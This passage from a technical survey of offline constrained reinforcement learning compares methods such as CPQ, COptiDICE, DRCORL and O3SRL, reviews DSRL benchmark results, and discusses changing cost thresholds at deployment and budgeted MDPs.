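Le and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated tasks. In one, FrozenLake, an agent tries to cross an 8 × 8 grid to a goal, and an episode ends when it gets there or falls into a hole. They capped the probability of a fall at 0.1, about three quarters of the behaviour policy's rate, and gave the algorithm 5,000 recorded episodes.

The learned policies stayed within the cap throughout, and their success in reaching the goal converged to that of an online agent trained without a constraint. They did much better than the behaviour policy on both measures. But FrozenLake is an easy test of a constraint, because an agent that falls into a hole can't reach the goal, so avoiding holes mostly improves both reward and safety. Matching the unconstrained agent shows that the cap had almost no effect on success.

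It is unclear how well the data covered the grid. The main text describes the behaviour policy as the shortest path with some random mistakes, but in the appendix it acts at random 95% of the time. A fall rate of about 13% fits the first description better. The theorem does not explain the good result either. With B = 30, V̄ is 31, and the theorem requires at least 4.7 billion records even at ε = 1, a value too coarse to be useful when the cost is a probability. The step size was 50, whereas the bound on the number of rounds would require a step size below 0.01 for any tolerance below 1.

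CarRacing is much harder. The agent receives 96 × 96 colour images and chooses among 12 combinations of steering, gas and brake. It earns reward for covering new stretches of track and loses a little at every time step. Two constraints limited braking and distance from the centre of the lane, each capped at 75% of the value for an online agent trained without constraints. Fast driving conflicts with both because it encourages cutting corners and braking hard for turns. The dataset had about 1,500 episodes and 94,000 transitions from the online agent's randomised driving.

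Early rounds exceeded the braking cap. The final mixture satisfied both caps, and its main objective was comparable to the unconstrained online agent's. Le and colleagues also searched a grid of fixed penalties, using FQI and the older least-squares policy iteration. Only about 10% of the policies satisfied both caps, and all of them came from FQI. Small changes in the penalties could change the costs sharply, as they do for the courier near λ = 6.

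Nearly all the policies in the CarRacing mixture satisfied the constraints on their own. Le and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants a single policy can pick the best one according to FQE. This works when at least one policy in the mixture is both safe and good. The courier's mixture has no such policy, since each one either breaks the cap or earns only 4. Keeping the individual policies is also useful if the threshold changes later.

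In a separate comparison, they evaluated one chosen policy on each task with FQE and three established estimators, using between 10% and 100% of the data and running 30 trials for each amount. On FrozenLake, FQE was competitive with doubly robust methods, which combine importance weighting with a learned model. On CarRacing, it was significantly more accurate. The CarRacing policy was deterministic and the recorded episodes lasted up to 469 steps, so almost no episode matched the policy from start to finish, and plain importance weighting typically estimated zero. If the quantity is a safety cost, zero is the most dangerous estimate because it makes the policy look perfectly safe. The doubly robust methods did poorly because their model could not predict images several steps ahead.

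Testing one policy per task gives limited evidence for ranking estimators, and Le and colleagues call for a thorough benchmark. FQE's accuracy matters more here than in ordinary batch learning because its cost estimates determine both how the multiplier is updated and when the algorithm stops. If FQE underestimates the cost, the algorithm can certify a policy that exceeds the cap. A similar problem can arise with online cost critics.

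### Learning with less coverage

Later theoretical work tries to relax the assumptions about functions and data. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) still requires the data to cover the candidate policies, but its function families only have to contain the value functions and the importance weights of an optimal policy, rather than represent every regression target. These weights are ratios of how often the policy and the data visit each state-action pair, so they aren't multiplied together over an episode. The number of samples needed for error ε grows as 1/ε², and the returned policy satisfies the constraints approximately.

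Weakening the coverage requirement itself is harder for a primal-dual method. Under partial coverage, the data need to cover only a good policy, such as the optimal one. In ordinary batch learning, an algorithm can handle this with pessimistic estimates for actions that are rare in the data. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) points out that, with a constraint, the algorithm must also estimate the costs of all its intermediate policies, because it uses those estimates to update the multiplier.

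Suppose the courier's records contain slow trips and trips on a second, moderately fast route, and the best policy within the cap mixes the two. The data then cover the optimal policy. But while λ is low, the penalised reward is highest for the fastest route, which the records don't include. If the regression predicts a low cost for that route, λ falls and the algorithm keeps choosing it. The method therefore again needs data that cover every policy, because the multiplier update can lead it to choose policies outside the data.

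*A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) overcomes this for problems where a linear model describes states and actions using known features. The data need to cover only the relevant directions in feature space rather than every state and action. The paper claims that its algorithm is the first computationally efficient one to need only on the order of 1/ε² samples under partial coverage.

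*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) goes beyond linear models with the PDOCRL algorithm, which avoids evaluating intermediate policies that the data do not support. PDOCRL is computationally efficient given standard optimisation routines, and needs about 1/ε² samples to find a policy that is nearly optimal and nearly within the cost cap. It requires neither the distribution that generated the data nor a reference policy. The paper lists it as the only method in its comparison that combines these properties. The designer must still assume that the function families contain the right functions and that the data cover a good policy, and neither assumption is easy to check from the dataset alone.

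## Deep learning methods for fixed datasets

The coverage assumptions behind these theorems fail for a robot with continuous joint torques, because almost every possible action in a given state is missing from the data. A neural network still estimates the reward and cost of such actions, but the data contain no outcomes to check those estimates against. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) extended the algorithm of Le and colleagues to continuous actions in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, but it diverged on all three simulated robots they tried. They attribute this to large errors in the estimated values of missing actions.

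### How a policy finds the errors

Gao, Ding and colleagues found that in online training, policies tend to pick actions whose cost the critic underestimates. For actions missing from the data, the errors in estimated reward and cost can be far larger. An online agent would discover the mistake by trying the action, but a batch learner never tries it. If the records contain only fast and slow trips, and the network predicts a reward of 12 and no cost for an unused new road, the courier will take the new road every time.

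Errors in cost estimates are more dangerous than errors in reward estimates. If the network halves every reward, the courier's best policy is still p = 0.25. If it halves every cost, p = 0.5 appears to meet the cap, and the courier incurs twice the permitted cost. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) argue in *COptiDICE* that reward estimates only need to rank actions correctly. They are right that meeting the cap depends on the absolute size of the cost estimates, but ranking actions by reward isn't quite enough under a cap, because the best policy also depends on how much reward each action yields per unit of cost.

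One remedy is to add a second constraint that keeps the policy close to the behaviour policy, but Xu and colleagues point out that this constraint can conflict with the cost cap. If the recorded courier went fast half the time and the new policy may change that probability by at most 0.1, no allowed policy meets a cap of 0.25. They tested this approach by adding a learned multiplier to BCQ and BEAR, two batch methods that keep the policy close to the data. BEAR-Lagrangian had one multiplier for the cap and another for closeness, and the two rose in turn until they outweighed the reward.

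### Cloning only the safe episodes

BC-Safe discards every recorded episode whose cost exceeds the threshold and trains a network to copy the actions in the rest, without using value estimates. The threshold is used only to filter the episodes, so changing it requires filtering and training again. The papers that use BC-Safe as a baseline contain no proofs about the cost of the policy it learns.

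With d = 0.25, only slow trips pass the filter, and the cloned courier earns 4. But risky trips can also pass if they happen to have a low cost. Suppose a route costs 10 on one trip in ten and nothing otherwise. Nine trips in ten pass, so the clone learns to take a route whose expected cost is 1, four times the cap. Small copying mistakes can also lead the robot into states that no safe episode visited.

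### CPQ: treating unfamiliar actions as costly

Constraints penalized Q-learning (CPQ), the method of Xu and colleagues, can combine good stretches from safe and unsafe episodes. It has four parts:

1. Train a generative network on the recorded actions, and use it to flag any action of the current policy that looks unfamiliar.
2. Train the cost critic Q_c on the data, but push up its estimates for flagged actions, in practice towards 1.5d.
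3. Train the reward critic Q_r on the target r + γ · 1(Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ d) · Q_r(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the current policy would take next and 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
4. Choose the policy that maximises 1(Q_c(s, a) ≤ d) · Q_r(s, a).

Xu and colleagues' method does not use a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the cost limit. They tried one, but it worked badly with their deliberately distorted cost critic. The method assigns a value of zero to any action that fails the cost test, which is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, as their theory assumes.

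The threshold therefore applies to the future cost of each action in each state, which is stricter than a cap on J_c. The fast route has a cost of 1, so it exceeds the threshold at d = 0.25 and the courier always takes the slow route. In the two-district example with d = 0.5, the fast route exceeds the threshold in both districts, so the courier would earn 4 when the optimum is 12, even if CPQ's estimates were perfect.

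Xu and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty weight α raises the cost estimate of every flagged action to the threshold d. Their condition on α wrongly assumes that a matrix has no negative entries, but the result is easy to repair. If flagged actions are at most ε times as likely in the data as in the sampler that proposes them, the penalty raises their estimates by at least α/(2ε), so α = 2εd is enough. By the same formula, the increase spreads to familiar actions that lead to states where the policy takes flagged ones. The detector also flags some familiar actions by mistake, and Xu and colleagues give this as the reason CPQ's cost sometimes stayed well below the threshold.

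A second theorem states that the policy's estimated cost ends up at or below d in every recorded state. Xu and colleagues conclude that the policy will satisfy the constraint, but this follows only if the critic does not underestimate the true cost.

### COptiDICE: reweighting the records under a cost bound

COptiDICE, the method of Lee and colleagues, returns to the linear programme over occupancy measures. Let w(s, a) be the new policy's share of visits to a state-action pair, divided by the pair's share of the data, and let E_D denote an average over the records. The method looks for weights that

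maximise E_D( w r ) − α E_D( f(w) ) subject to E_D( w c ) ≤ (1 − γ)d

and to the usual equations that balance visits to each state. The convex function f penalises weights far from 1, which keeps the policy near the data. With a multiplier λ for the cap and a multiplier V(s) for each balance equation, the choice f(w) = (w − 1)²/2 gives the solution

w(s, a) = max( 0, 1 + ( r − λc + γ E V(s′) − V(s) )/α ).

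Only λ and V remain unknown, and solving a single convex minimisation problem gives both, whereas a primal-dual method has to train a policy, a critic and a multiplier against one another. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the full derivation. The formula does not use the value of any unrecorded action. The designer then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, each weighted by w.

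If half the courier's recorded trips are fast, the solution at d = 0.25 weights fast trips by 0.5 and slow trips by 1.5, so p = 0.25. The multiplier is 6 + α. Like an entropy bonus, the penalty f removes the jump at λ = 6, so a single policy can meet the cap exactly.

Lee and colleagues found that this version often broke the cap in practice, because E_D(wc) is still an estimate from limited data. The full method therefore constrains a pessimistic estimate, found by reweighting the records to maximize the estimated cost while keeping the KL divergence from the original data at or below ε and preserving the balance equations. Suppose fast trips cost 0 or 2 equally often. With ε = 0.01, the worst reweighting puts 60% of the fast trips' weight on those that cost 2. This raises their average cost from 1 to 1.2, so p falls to about 0.21 and the reward to 5.25.

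Their proofs show that these problems reduce to the minimisations the algorithm performs, but not that the policy's true cost is within the cap. The designer chooses ε by hand, and a practical shortcut weakens the bound further. The pessimistic figure contains the logarithm of an average over all records, and the algorithm replaces that average with averages over small batches. Because the logarithm is concave, this biases the figure downwards, which is the unsafe direction. Lee and colleagues report that batches of about 1,024 records worked well.

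The first test used 10,000 random finite problems with a cost threshold of 0.1. When the behaviour policy's cost was 0.09, staying close to the data helped, and a constrained variant of SPIBB did better than solving the estimated model directly. When the behaviour policy's cost was 0.11, staying close to it led to violations of the threshold, and only the version with the pessimistic bound generally met it.

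### Diffusion regularisation with safe adaptation

A dataset collected from several policies can contain incompatible behaviours. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that averages their actions drives into it. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore models the behaviour policy with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic actions. Diffusion models are slow to sample from, so the paper's method, DRCORL, uses the model only during training, to penalise a simpler and faster policy for straying from the recorded behaviour. The penalty uses a form of KL divergence that favours settling on one behaviour over averaging them all.

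DRCORL applies the cost threshold d through a switching rule like CRPO's. It trains several cost critics and estimates cost as their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. When the estimate is below d − h⁻, it takes steps that increase reward, and when the estimate is above d + h⁺, it takes steps that reduce cost. In between, it combines the reward and cost gradients. If they conflict, it first removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other.

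A courier with one parameter can get stuck in the band because the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so removing the conflict leaves no update. With h⁻ = h⁺ = 0.05, a courier that starts at p = 0 stops at 0.20, and one that starts at p = 1 stops at 0.30, over the cap. A network with many parameters can usually still move in some direction.

Guo and colleagues prove that the learned policy's cost exceeds the behaviour policy's by at most a term that grows with the distance between the two policies. With γ = 0.99, costs of up to 1 per step and a KL divergence of 0.01, that term is at least 1,414, while the highest discounted cost any policy can have is 100. The bound also doesn't involve the threshold, unlike their convergence theorem, which limits both the lost reward and the excess cost of a weighted average of the policies. That theorem covers only finite problems, and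 its proof omits the penalty that ties the policy to the data.

### O3SRL: choosing the multiplier as a bandit

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the multiplier but simplify how it changes. ("Online" refers here to optimising round by round, not to acting in the environment.) Their method, O3SRL, picks λ from K fixed values between 0 and C. Each round has three steps:

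1. Draw λ from the current probabilities over the K values.
2. Replace each recorded reward with r − λ(c − (1 − γ)d), and train an ordinary batch algorithm on the result.
3. Lower the probability of that λ according to the penalised return it produced, by more when the return is high.

Multipliers that produce low returns become more likely. These are the large multipliers when the policy exceeds the cap and the small ones when it is below the cap. Step 3 uses EXP3, a procedure from research on multi-armed bandits, where a gambler learns which of several slot machines pays best.

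Chemingui and colleagues prove that, after T rounds, the average policy and multiplier are within an error of order

(error of the batch algorithm) + √(K/T) + 1/K

of an equilibrium, where neither the policy nor λ could do better by changing. In the detailed proof, the last term is 1/((1 − γ)K), which is 20 for the K = 5 and γ = 0.99 that they tested, with a threshold of 5. The theorem also assumes that the return in step 3 is correct on average. O3SRL avoids a separate evaluation procedure, but this assumption asks for exactly what off-policy evaluation tries to provide.

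They also argue that any upper limit C on the multiplier gives an equivalent problem. The courier is a counterexample, because it always goes fast when C = 5. C has to exceed the optimal multiplier, as in the algorithm of Le and colleagues. The O3SRL experiments support this. With C = 2, O3SRL exceeded the threshold on five of eight tasks, by a factor of 13 in the worst case, and with C = 5 it exceeded it on none.

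The tested version takes ten gradient steps per round and returns the last policy, while the theorem assumes near-optimal policies and applies to their average. In the courier example, the last policy would be useless. The network's last policy may work because λ changes every ten small steps, so the network in effect trains on the average penalty.

### The DSRL benchmark

Most of these methods have been tested on DSRL, a collection of fixed datasets that Liu and others published in 2024 so that researchers could train on the same data. Its tasks come from three simulators: Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym and the driving simulator MetaDrive. The scores in the table below are only from the first two. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, a ball, car, drone or ant either runs down a corridor within a speed limit or circles inside a safe zone.

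The usual scores are

normalised reward = (R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min) and normalised cost = C/d,

where R and C are the policy's average totals per episode, and R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest reward totals for the task, typically taken from the dataset. A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1, and only safe policies compete on reward. Guo and colleagues add up costs without discounting in this score, although their constraint is on discounted cost. At γ = 0.99, a cost at step 200 counts in full towards the score but only 0.13 towards the constraint.

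The table shows how many tasks each method solved safely in three papers. The figures in brackets count only safe policies with a normalised reward of at least 0.3, an arbitrary cutoff that excludes robots that barely perform the task. The results at a threshold of 5 come from Chemingui and colleagues, those at 10 from Guo and colleagues, and those at 20 from *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025).

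| Method | Threshold 5, eight tasks | Threshold 10, four tasks | Threshold 20, nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 1 (1) | not tested | not tested |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | not tested | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 1 (0) | 2 (1) | 3 (0) |
| CPQ | 5 (2) | 3 (1) | 8 (1) |
| COptiDICE | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 4 (2) |
| DRCORL | not tested | 4 (4) | not tested |
| O3SRL | 8 (7) | not tested | not tested |

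O3SRL was the only one of nine methods to satisfy the cost threshold of 5 on all eight tasks. FISOR, a diffusion method designed to avoid all violations, satisfied it on six. Among the safe methods, O3SRL had the highest reward on two tasks, the second highest on five and the third highest on CarRun. With a threshold of 10, it was safe on six of seven further tasks.

On DroneRun, O3SRL's normalised cost averaged 0.68 over three training runs, below the limit of 1, but the standard deviation was 1.18. Because costs can't be negative, two of the policies must have had costs close to zero and the third about twice the limit. A designer who deploys one of these policies could therefore exceed the limit even though the average is below it.

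DRCORL's perfect score covers only four tasks, and the results table doesn't show the spread between runs. The baselines' scores also depend on who ran them. On the Hopper task, CPQ had no cost in Guo and colleagues' runs with a threshold of 10, but a cost of about 61 units in Wachi and colleagues' runs with a threshold of 20. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports consistently better results than strong baselines across 38 DSRL tasks. Its method trains a sequence model with a penalty based on learned reward and cost estimates.

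### Why the policies are unsafe or too cautious

Wachi and colleagues attribute both failures largely to off-policy evaluation. This is consistent with the unsafe policies and explains why tight thresholds are so hard to meet. If the evaluation underestimates a policy's cost by five units, the policy can incur twice the permitted cost at a threshold of 5, but only an eighth more than permitted at a threshold of 40.

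Estimation error is only part of the explanation. CPQ was safe on eight of nine tasks at a threshold of 20, but its normalised reward was at most 0.22 on seven of those eight. Its test on every action and the spread of its cost penalty both push it towards safe behaviour with low reward.

Converting COptiDICE's normalised costs back into units reveals a different problem. On the five tasks that appear in both papers, its policies incurred 16 to 87 units of cost at a threshold of 5, and 14 to 70 at a threshold of 20. The cost was higher under the tighter threshold on every task, while the normalised reward changed by at most 0.04. The results come from separate experiments, so small differences mean little, but lowering the threshold from 20 to 5 should have visibly changed the behaviour. The method's tendency to stay close to the data may have outweighed the cost constraint.

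Choosing the settings is also difficult. Chemingui and colleagues also trained policies with a fixed λ on DroneCircle. As λ increased over five values, the cost was 18, 17, 2.5, 0 and 0 times the threshold. The best safe policy earned 0.47, nearly as much as O3SRL's 0.49. They object that picking the right fixed λ requires trials in the environment. The same objection applies to O3SRL's settings, since it took such trials to find that C = 2 was unsafe and C = 5 was safe.

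### Choosing a policy before deployment

A designer without access to the environment would have to choose between these candidates by their estimated costs. The evidence above suggests that these estimates are not reliable enough to approve a policy. The first version of COptiDICE met the cap by its own estimate but often exceeded it in the simulator. Fitted Q evaluation was much more accurate than its rivals on the CarRacing images, but that test covered only one policy.

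Selecting among candidate policies by their estimated costs also makes the errors worse. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true cost of 30, the cap is 25, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5. Each candidate has a 16% chance of appearing safe, so the probability that at least one does is 97%. A final check on held-out records reduces this bias but can't supply data on unrecorded actions. Confidence bounds based on importance weighting are valid without a model, but for long episodes they are usually too loose to show that any candidate meets the cap. Off-policy estimates are therefore better suited to rejecting candidates than to certifying one as safe.

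Wachi and colleagues accept this limit and add cautious trials in the environment. Their method, PLS, first trains a policy offline with a target reward and a target cost as inputs. It then runs the policy with targets known to be safe, measures the real cost, and moves to new targets only if a statistical model predicts with high confidence that they will also be safe. PLS met the cost threshold of 20 on all nine tasks, while the same kind of network with the usual fixed targets met it on seven. PLS had an advantage in this comparison because the baselines had no trials in the environment. Its safety guarantee depends on the statistical model being accurate, and Wachi and colleagues warn that a few unsafe deployments may still occur.

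## What a fixed threshold prevents at execution time

PLS can try several cost targets because its policy takes the target as an input. Most of the other methods discussed so far produce a policy for a single threshold. Carrara and colleagues object that existing CMDP algorithms, both online and batch, fix the threshold before training, so nobody can choose the level of risk while the policy is running. This is true of the algorithms that cap a cost, but their list of batch algorithms also includes the methods of Thomas, Petrik and Laroche, which don't. How much this limitation matters depends on how often the tolerated risk changes, and with how much notice.

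In farming, limits can change with long notice. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a grower who maximises yield under limits on water and nitrogen that depend on changing regulations. It also mentions crop-spraying drones, whose permitted power use depends on the battery, and planners who want to compare several thresholds before choosing one. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes faster changes. Advertisers set their own budgets in real time, and the advertising system has to allocate display channels accordingly. Driving conditions can change the limits on a car's speed, acceleration or distance from other vehicles during a trip.

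Carrara and colleagues simulated two such problems. In one, a car on a two-lane road earns reward for speed and incurs cost while in the opposite lane, so the threshold limits the share of time it spends there. In the other, a dialogue system has to fill in a three-entry form. It can ask the user to speak, but it misunderstands 60% of spoken answers. It can also ask the user to type on a keypad, which avoids errors but may make the user hang up. The threshold limits hang-ups, and an operator might well tolerate more of them on some days than others.

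Some tasks never need a second threshold. Kanwar and colleagues argue that where safety is critical, the policy should avoid unsafe states altogether, and that a positive threshold explicitly permits some unsafe behaviour. If zero is the only acceptable cost under all conditions, the user loses nothing if d is fixed at 0 before training.

### Where the threshold enters training

In a primal-dual method, d appears only in the multiplier update and not in the penalised reward that trains the policy. In CPO, it enters every update through the excess cost z = J_c(π_k) − d. Other methods use d in different places:

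| Method | Role of d during training |
|---|---|
| Log barrier | The penalty grows as d − J_c shrinks |
| CRPO | Comparing J_c with d decides between a reward step and a cost step |
| BC-Safe | Only episodes with a cost of at most d stay in the dataset |
| CPQ | Actions with an estimated future cost above d get a value of zero |
| COptiDICE | The reweighted records must have an average cost of at most (1 − γ)d |

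After training, the designer deploys a network that takes the current state and returns action probabilities. These calculations no longer run, and the threshold d is not an input to the network, so changing d has no effect on behaviour. The courier's whole policy is the number p = 0.25, which contains no information about the best p for another threshold.

The batch algorithm of Le and colleagues uses d in both its multiplier update and its stopping rule. At d = 0.25, the courier's mixture with p = 0.268 had a duality gap of 0.16 and passed with a tolerance of 0.2. The same mixture fails at d = 0.1, where the gap is 0.71 because its cost is well over the cap. It also fails at d = 0.5, where the gap is 1.56 because the mixture is safe but earns much less than it could. However, the estimated rewards and costs in the gap formula don't depend on d, so the designer can reuse them for a new threshold.

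### Why saving the multiplier is not enough

Saving the final λ along with the policy does not let a designer work out the policy for a new threshold. The courier's optimal multiplier is 6 at both d = 0.1 and d = 0.9, but it should go fast with probability 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

In any finite CMDP, the best reward is a concave, piecewise linear function of d. The slope at the current threshold is λ, which determines the segment but not the point on it. Le and colleagues state that, under mild conditions, every threshold has a penalty for which the constrained and penalised problems have the same optimal solutions. The courier problem meets their conditions at d = 0.25, but the constrained problem has only one solution there, while every p solves the penalised problem at λ = 6. Their statement is true only in the weaker sense that the constrained optimum is also an optimum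 of the penalised problem.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy with average cost c and threshold d, the objective for the multiplier λ is λ(d − c). Minimising it exactly would set λ to zero when c is below d and to its upper limit when c is above d, so the result depends only on which side of the threshold c is on.

An entropy bonus gives each threshold its own multiplier. With a bonus of weight T, the courier needs λ = 6 + T ln((1 − d)/d). But at T = 0.1, thresholds from 0.9 down to 0.1 correspond to multipliers from 5.78 to 6.22, so a small error in λ leads to a very different policy. The designer still has to train a policy for the new λ.

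### A new threshold before an episode or during one

If the threshold changes between episodes, the problem keeps its original form because the next episode starts afresh. The right policy for that episode is the one that solves the CMDP with the new budget β in place of d.

If the threshold changes during an episode, the right response also depends on the cost already incurred and the time left. An episode in Carrara and colleagues' driving task lasts 15 seconds. Without discounting, a cap of 0.2 allows an average of 3 seconds in the opposite lane. Suppose the car has driven for 6 seconds, 1 of them in the opposite lane, when the cap drops to 0.1, or 1.5 seconds. The car can then spend only half a second of the remaining 9 in the opposite lane. Switching to a policy trained with a cap of 0.1 may not be enough, because that policy doesn't account for the 1 second already used. If the car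 is overtaking, it may be unable to return to its lane within half a second, in which case no policy can meet the new cap.

With discounting, the remaining budget at step t is

β_t = ( β − Σ_{k<t} γ^k c_k ) / γ^t,

where c_k is the cost incurred at step k. The division by γ^t is needed because the expected future cost at step t is discounted from that step onwards, not from the start of the episode.

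Counting the cost already incurred in a run against the threshold is stricter than the original constraint. A courier with four trips a day and p = 0.25 on each has an expected total cost of 1, and J_c ≤ 1 doesn't require it to slow down after a fast trip. When the threshold changes mid-episode, the new value must apply either to the average over all runs or to the current run, given what has happened so far. Chemingui and colleagues apply it to the current run. At each step, their method looks for actions whose estimated future cost, added to the cost already incurred, is within the threshold.

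### Strict thresholds and retraining

The simplest remedy is to train for the strictest threshold that might apply. A policy that meets a low cap also meets every higher one, so the only loss is in reward. If the courier's cap varies between 0.1 and 0.5, a policy trained for 0.1 always earns 4.6, even when the cap is 0.5 and a policy trained for that cap could earn 7.

This loss can be severe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied the same threshold of 20 to six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, although researchers usually choose a threshold to suit each task. The returns of all four methods fell to near zero on the Push and Button tasks. This comparison is between tasks, not between conditions within one task, but it shows how much reward an agent can lose when the threshold happens to be too tight.

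Retraining avoids that loss and doesn't have to start from scratch. If a CPO courier at p = 0.25 gets a new cap of 0.5, it reaches the new optimum in four updates with δ = 0.01. If the cap drops to 0.1, it needs three updates, and the first two policies, with p = 0.189 and p = 0.134, are still over the new cap. Each update also needs a new batch of episodes. Without a simulator, the agent would incur those extra costs in the real environment.

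*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) presents SafeDSR, a method that speeds up retraining when the cost function changes, for example because obstacles have moved. SafeDSR separates the learned value function into parts for the environment's dynamics, the rewards and the costs, so a change in costs requires updating one weight matrix by supervised learning instead of adapting the whole network. Replacing the threshold d with a positive threshold β is equivalent to keeping d and multiplying every cost by d/β. SafeDSR could therefore in principle help when the threshold changes, though the policy would still have to adapt to the rescaled costs.

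Retraining is adequate for the grower, who may have months before new rules apply. It is too slow for a car, and Lin and colleagues note that retraining for each new budget during deployment is often impossible. Retraining also takes a lot of computation when there are many thresholds. In the tests by Chemingui and colleagues, all but one of the older methods needed a separate policy for each of three thresholds. With three random seeds and 38 tasks, each of those methods required 342 training runs. Chemingui and colleagues conclude that retraining takes longer than their approach, but they don't report training times for the methods they retrained.

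### Solving the linear programme again

When the transition probabilities are known and the state space is small, a new threshold changes one number in the linear programme over occupancy measures. The equations that balance visits to each state stay the same, and a solver can start from the old solution. For the courier, the new solution is x(fast) = β.

The designer can also re-solve the problem in the middle of an episode by putting all the starting probability on the current state and replacing the threshold with the remaining budget β_t. A fixed threshold is therefore hardly a limitation for small known models, if the solver is fast enough for the task.

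### A grid of policies

Without a model, the designer can train several policies in advance, each with a different fixed penalty λ, and choose among them once the threshold is known. Carrara and colleagues use this approach as their baseline. It takes ten training runs, while their method takes one. With two costs and ten penalties for each, a full grid would take 100 runs.

Trying more penalties doesn't necessarily produce more policies to choose from. The courier's behaviour changes only at λ = 6, so a grid of ten other penalties yields at most two distinct policies. If the threshold lies between their expected costs, the designer has to mix the riskiest policy that meets the threshold with the safest one that exceeds it. Carrara and colleagues point out that finding the right mix takes many simulations, because the policies have to be run to measure their costs and the measurements vary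 widely.

Lin and colleagues raise a related objection to a grid of policies trained for different thresholds, which is that a fine grid takes a lot of training and a coarse one can't precisely cover the budgets in between. This overstates the difficulty for a cap on expected cost, because a mixture of two neighbouring policies can meet any budget between their costs. But Lin and colleagues require every run to stay within its budget, and mixing doesn't help with that, because an advertiser whose campaign draws the more expensive policy would still overspend.

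### Re-weighting stored policies

The designer can find the best mixture of any set of stored policies with a small linear programme. Let R_i and C_i be the estimated reward and cost of policy i, and w_i the probability of drawing it at the start of an episode. The programme is to

maximise Σ_i w_i R_i subject to Σ_i w_i C_i ≤ β, Σ_i w_i = 1 and w_i ≥ 0 for every i.

Apart from the sign conditions, the programme has only two constraints, so the best mixture needs at most two policies. Solving it requires no new training, because the algorithm of Le and colleagues already stores the estimates needed for every policy it learns, although its own mixture weights the policies equally.

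Take three invented policies. A has a reward of 40 and a cost of 2, B has 70 and 8, and C has 90 and 20. The best weights for budgets of 5 and 17 are:

| Budget β | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 55 |
| 17 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 17 | 85 |

Without mixing, the designer would have to use A at the first budget and B at the second, for rewards of 40 and 70.

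The dual bound limits how much a newly trained policy could add. If policy i is optimal for a penalty λ_i, no policy within the budget can achieve a return above R_i − λ_i(C_i − β). Suppose A, B and C are optimal for penalties of 6, 3 and 1. At β = 5, the lowest of the three bounds is 40 + 6 × 3 = 58, from A, so the mixture is at most 3 below the optimum. At β = 17, the lowest is 87, from C, and the mixture is at most 2 below. A designer can use these gaps to decide whether another training run is worthwhile.

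Re-weighting is limited by the stored policies and the accuracy of their estimates. If the budget is below 2, the programme has no solution, because even A exceeds it. If B's cost is estimated at 8 but is really 11, the mixture for β = 5 has an expected cost of 6.5. Policies from a single training run may also cover too narrow a range. In Le and colleagues' CarRacing test, nearly all the policies in the mixture met both caps on their own, so there would be few riskier policies to use if the caps were relaxed. Training at widely spaced penalties gives a more useful set.

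If the cap on expected cost changes only between episodes, the designer may need only a few well-spaced policies with accurate estimates of their average reward and cost. The weights on these policies don't help once an episode has started, because they rely on averages taken from the start of the episode. Changing them mid-episode would require estimates of every policy's future reward and cost from the current state. Fitted Q evaluation can provide these estimates, but Chemingui and colleagues argue that they are not reliable enough to keep a policy safe.

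Their own experiment gives more mixed results. They trained one policy to maximise reward and another to minimise cost, and switched between their actions at each step. When fitted Q evaluation supplied all the estimates, the combined policy stayed within the average cost limit on 34 of 38 tasks, the same number as with their preferred estimates. Errors in the estimates mainly reduced reward, and normalised reward on CarCircle fell from 0.69 to 0.18. The estimated costs of the available actions were often over the limit, and the method then chose the action with the lowest estimated cost.

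## Budgeted Markov decision processes

To change the budget during an episode, the agent must know what each possible budget is worth from its current state. Boutilier and Lu (2016), in *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, made this part of the problem by defining the budgeted Markov decision process (BMDP). A BMDP has the states, actions, rewards and costs of a CMDP, but replaces the threshold d with a range of budgets from 0 to β_max. Its solution is a single policy that takes both the state s and the budget β as inputs. For every s and every β in the range, this policy earns the highest expected reward possible from s with an expected cost of at most β.

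Boutilier and Lu had advertising in mind. The cost is the money spent on ads for one user, and the advertiser wants to compare the effect of spending an extra dollar on different users. They assume that every state has an action with no cost, so even a budget of zero is feasible.

### Planning for every budget at once

Let V_t(s, β) be the highest expected reward with t steps left. If the policy doesn't randomise,

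V_t(s, β) = max of r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_{t−1}(s′, b(s′))

subject to c(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) b(s′) ≤ β,

where the maximum is over the action a and over the budgets b(s′). The policy gives each possible next state its own budget, and only their average has to fit within β.

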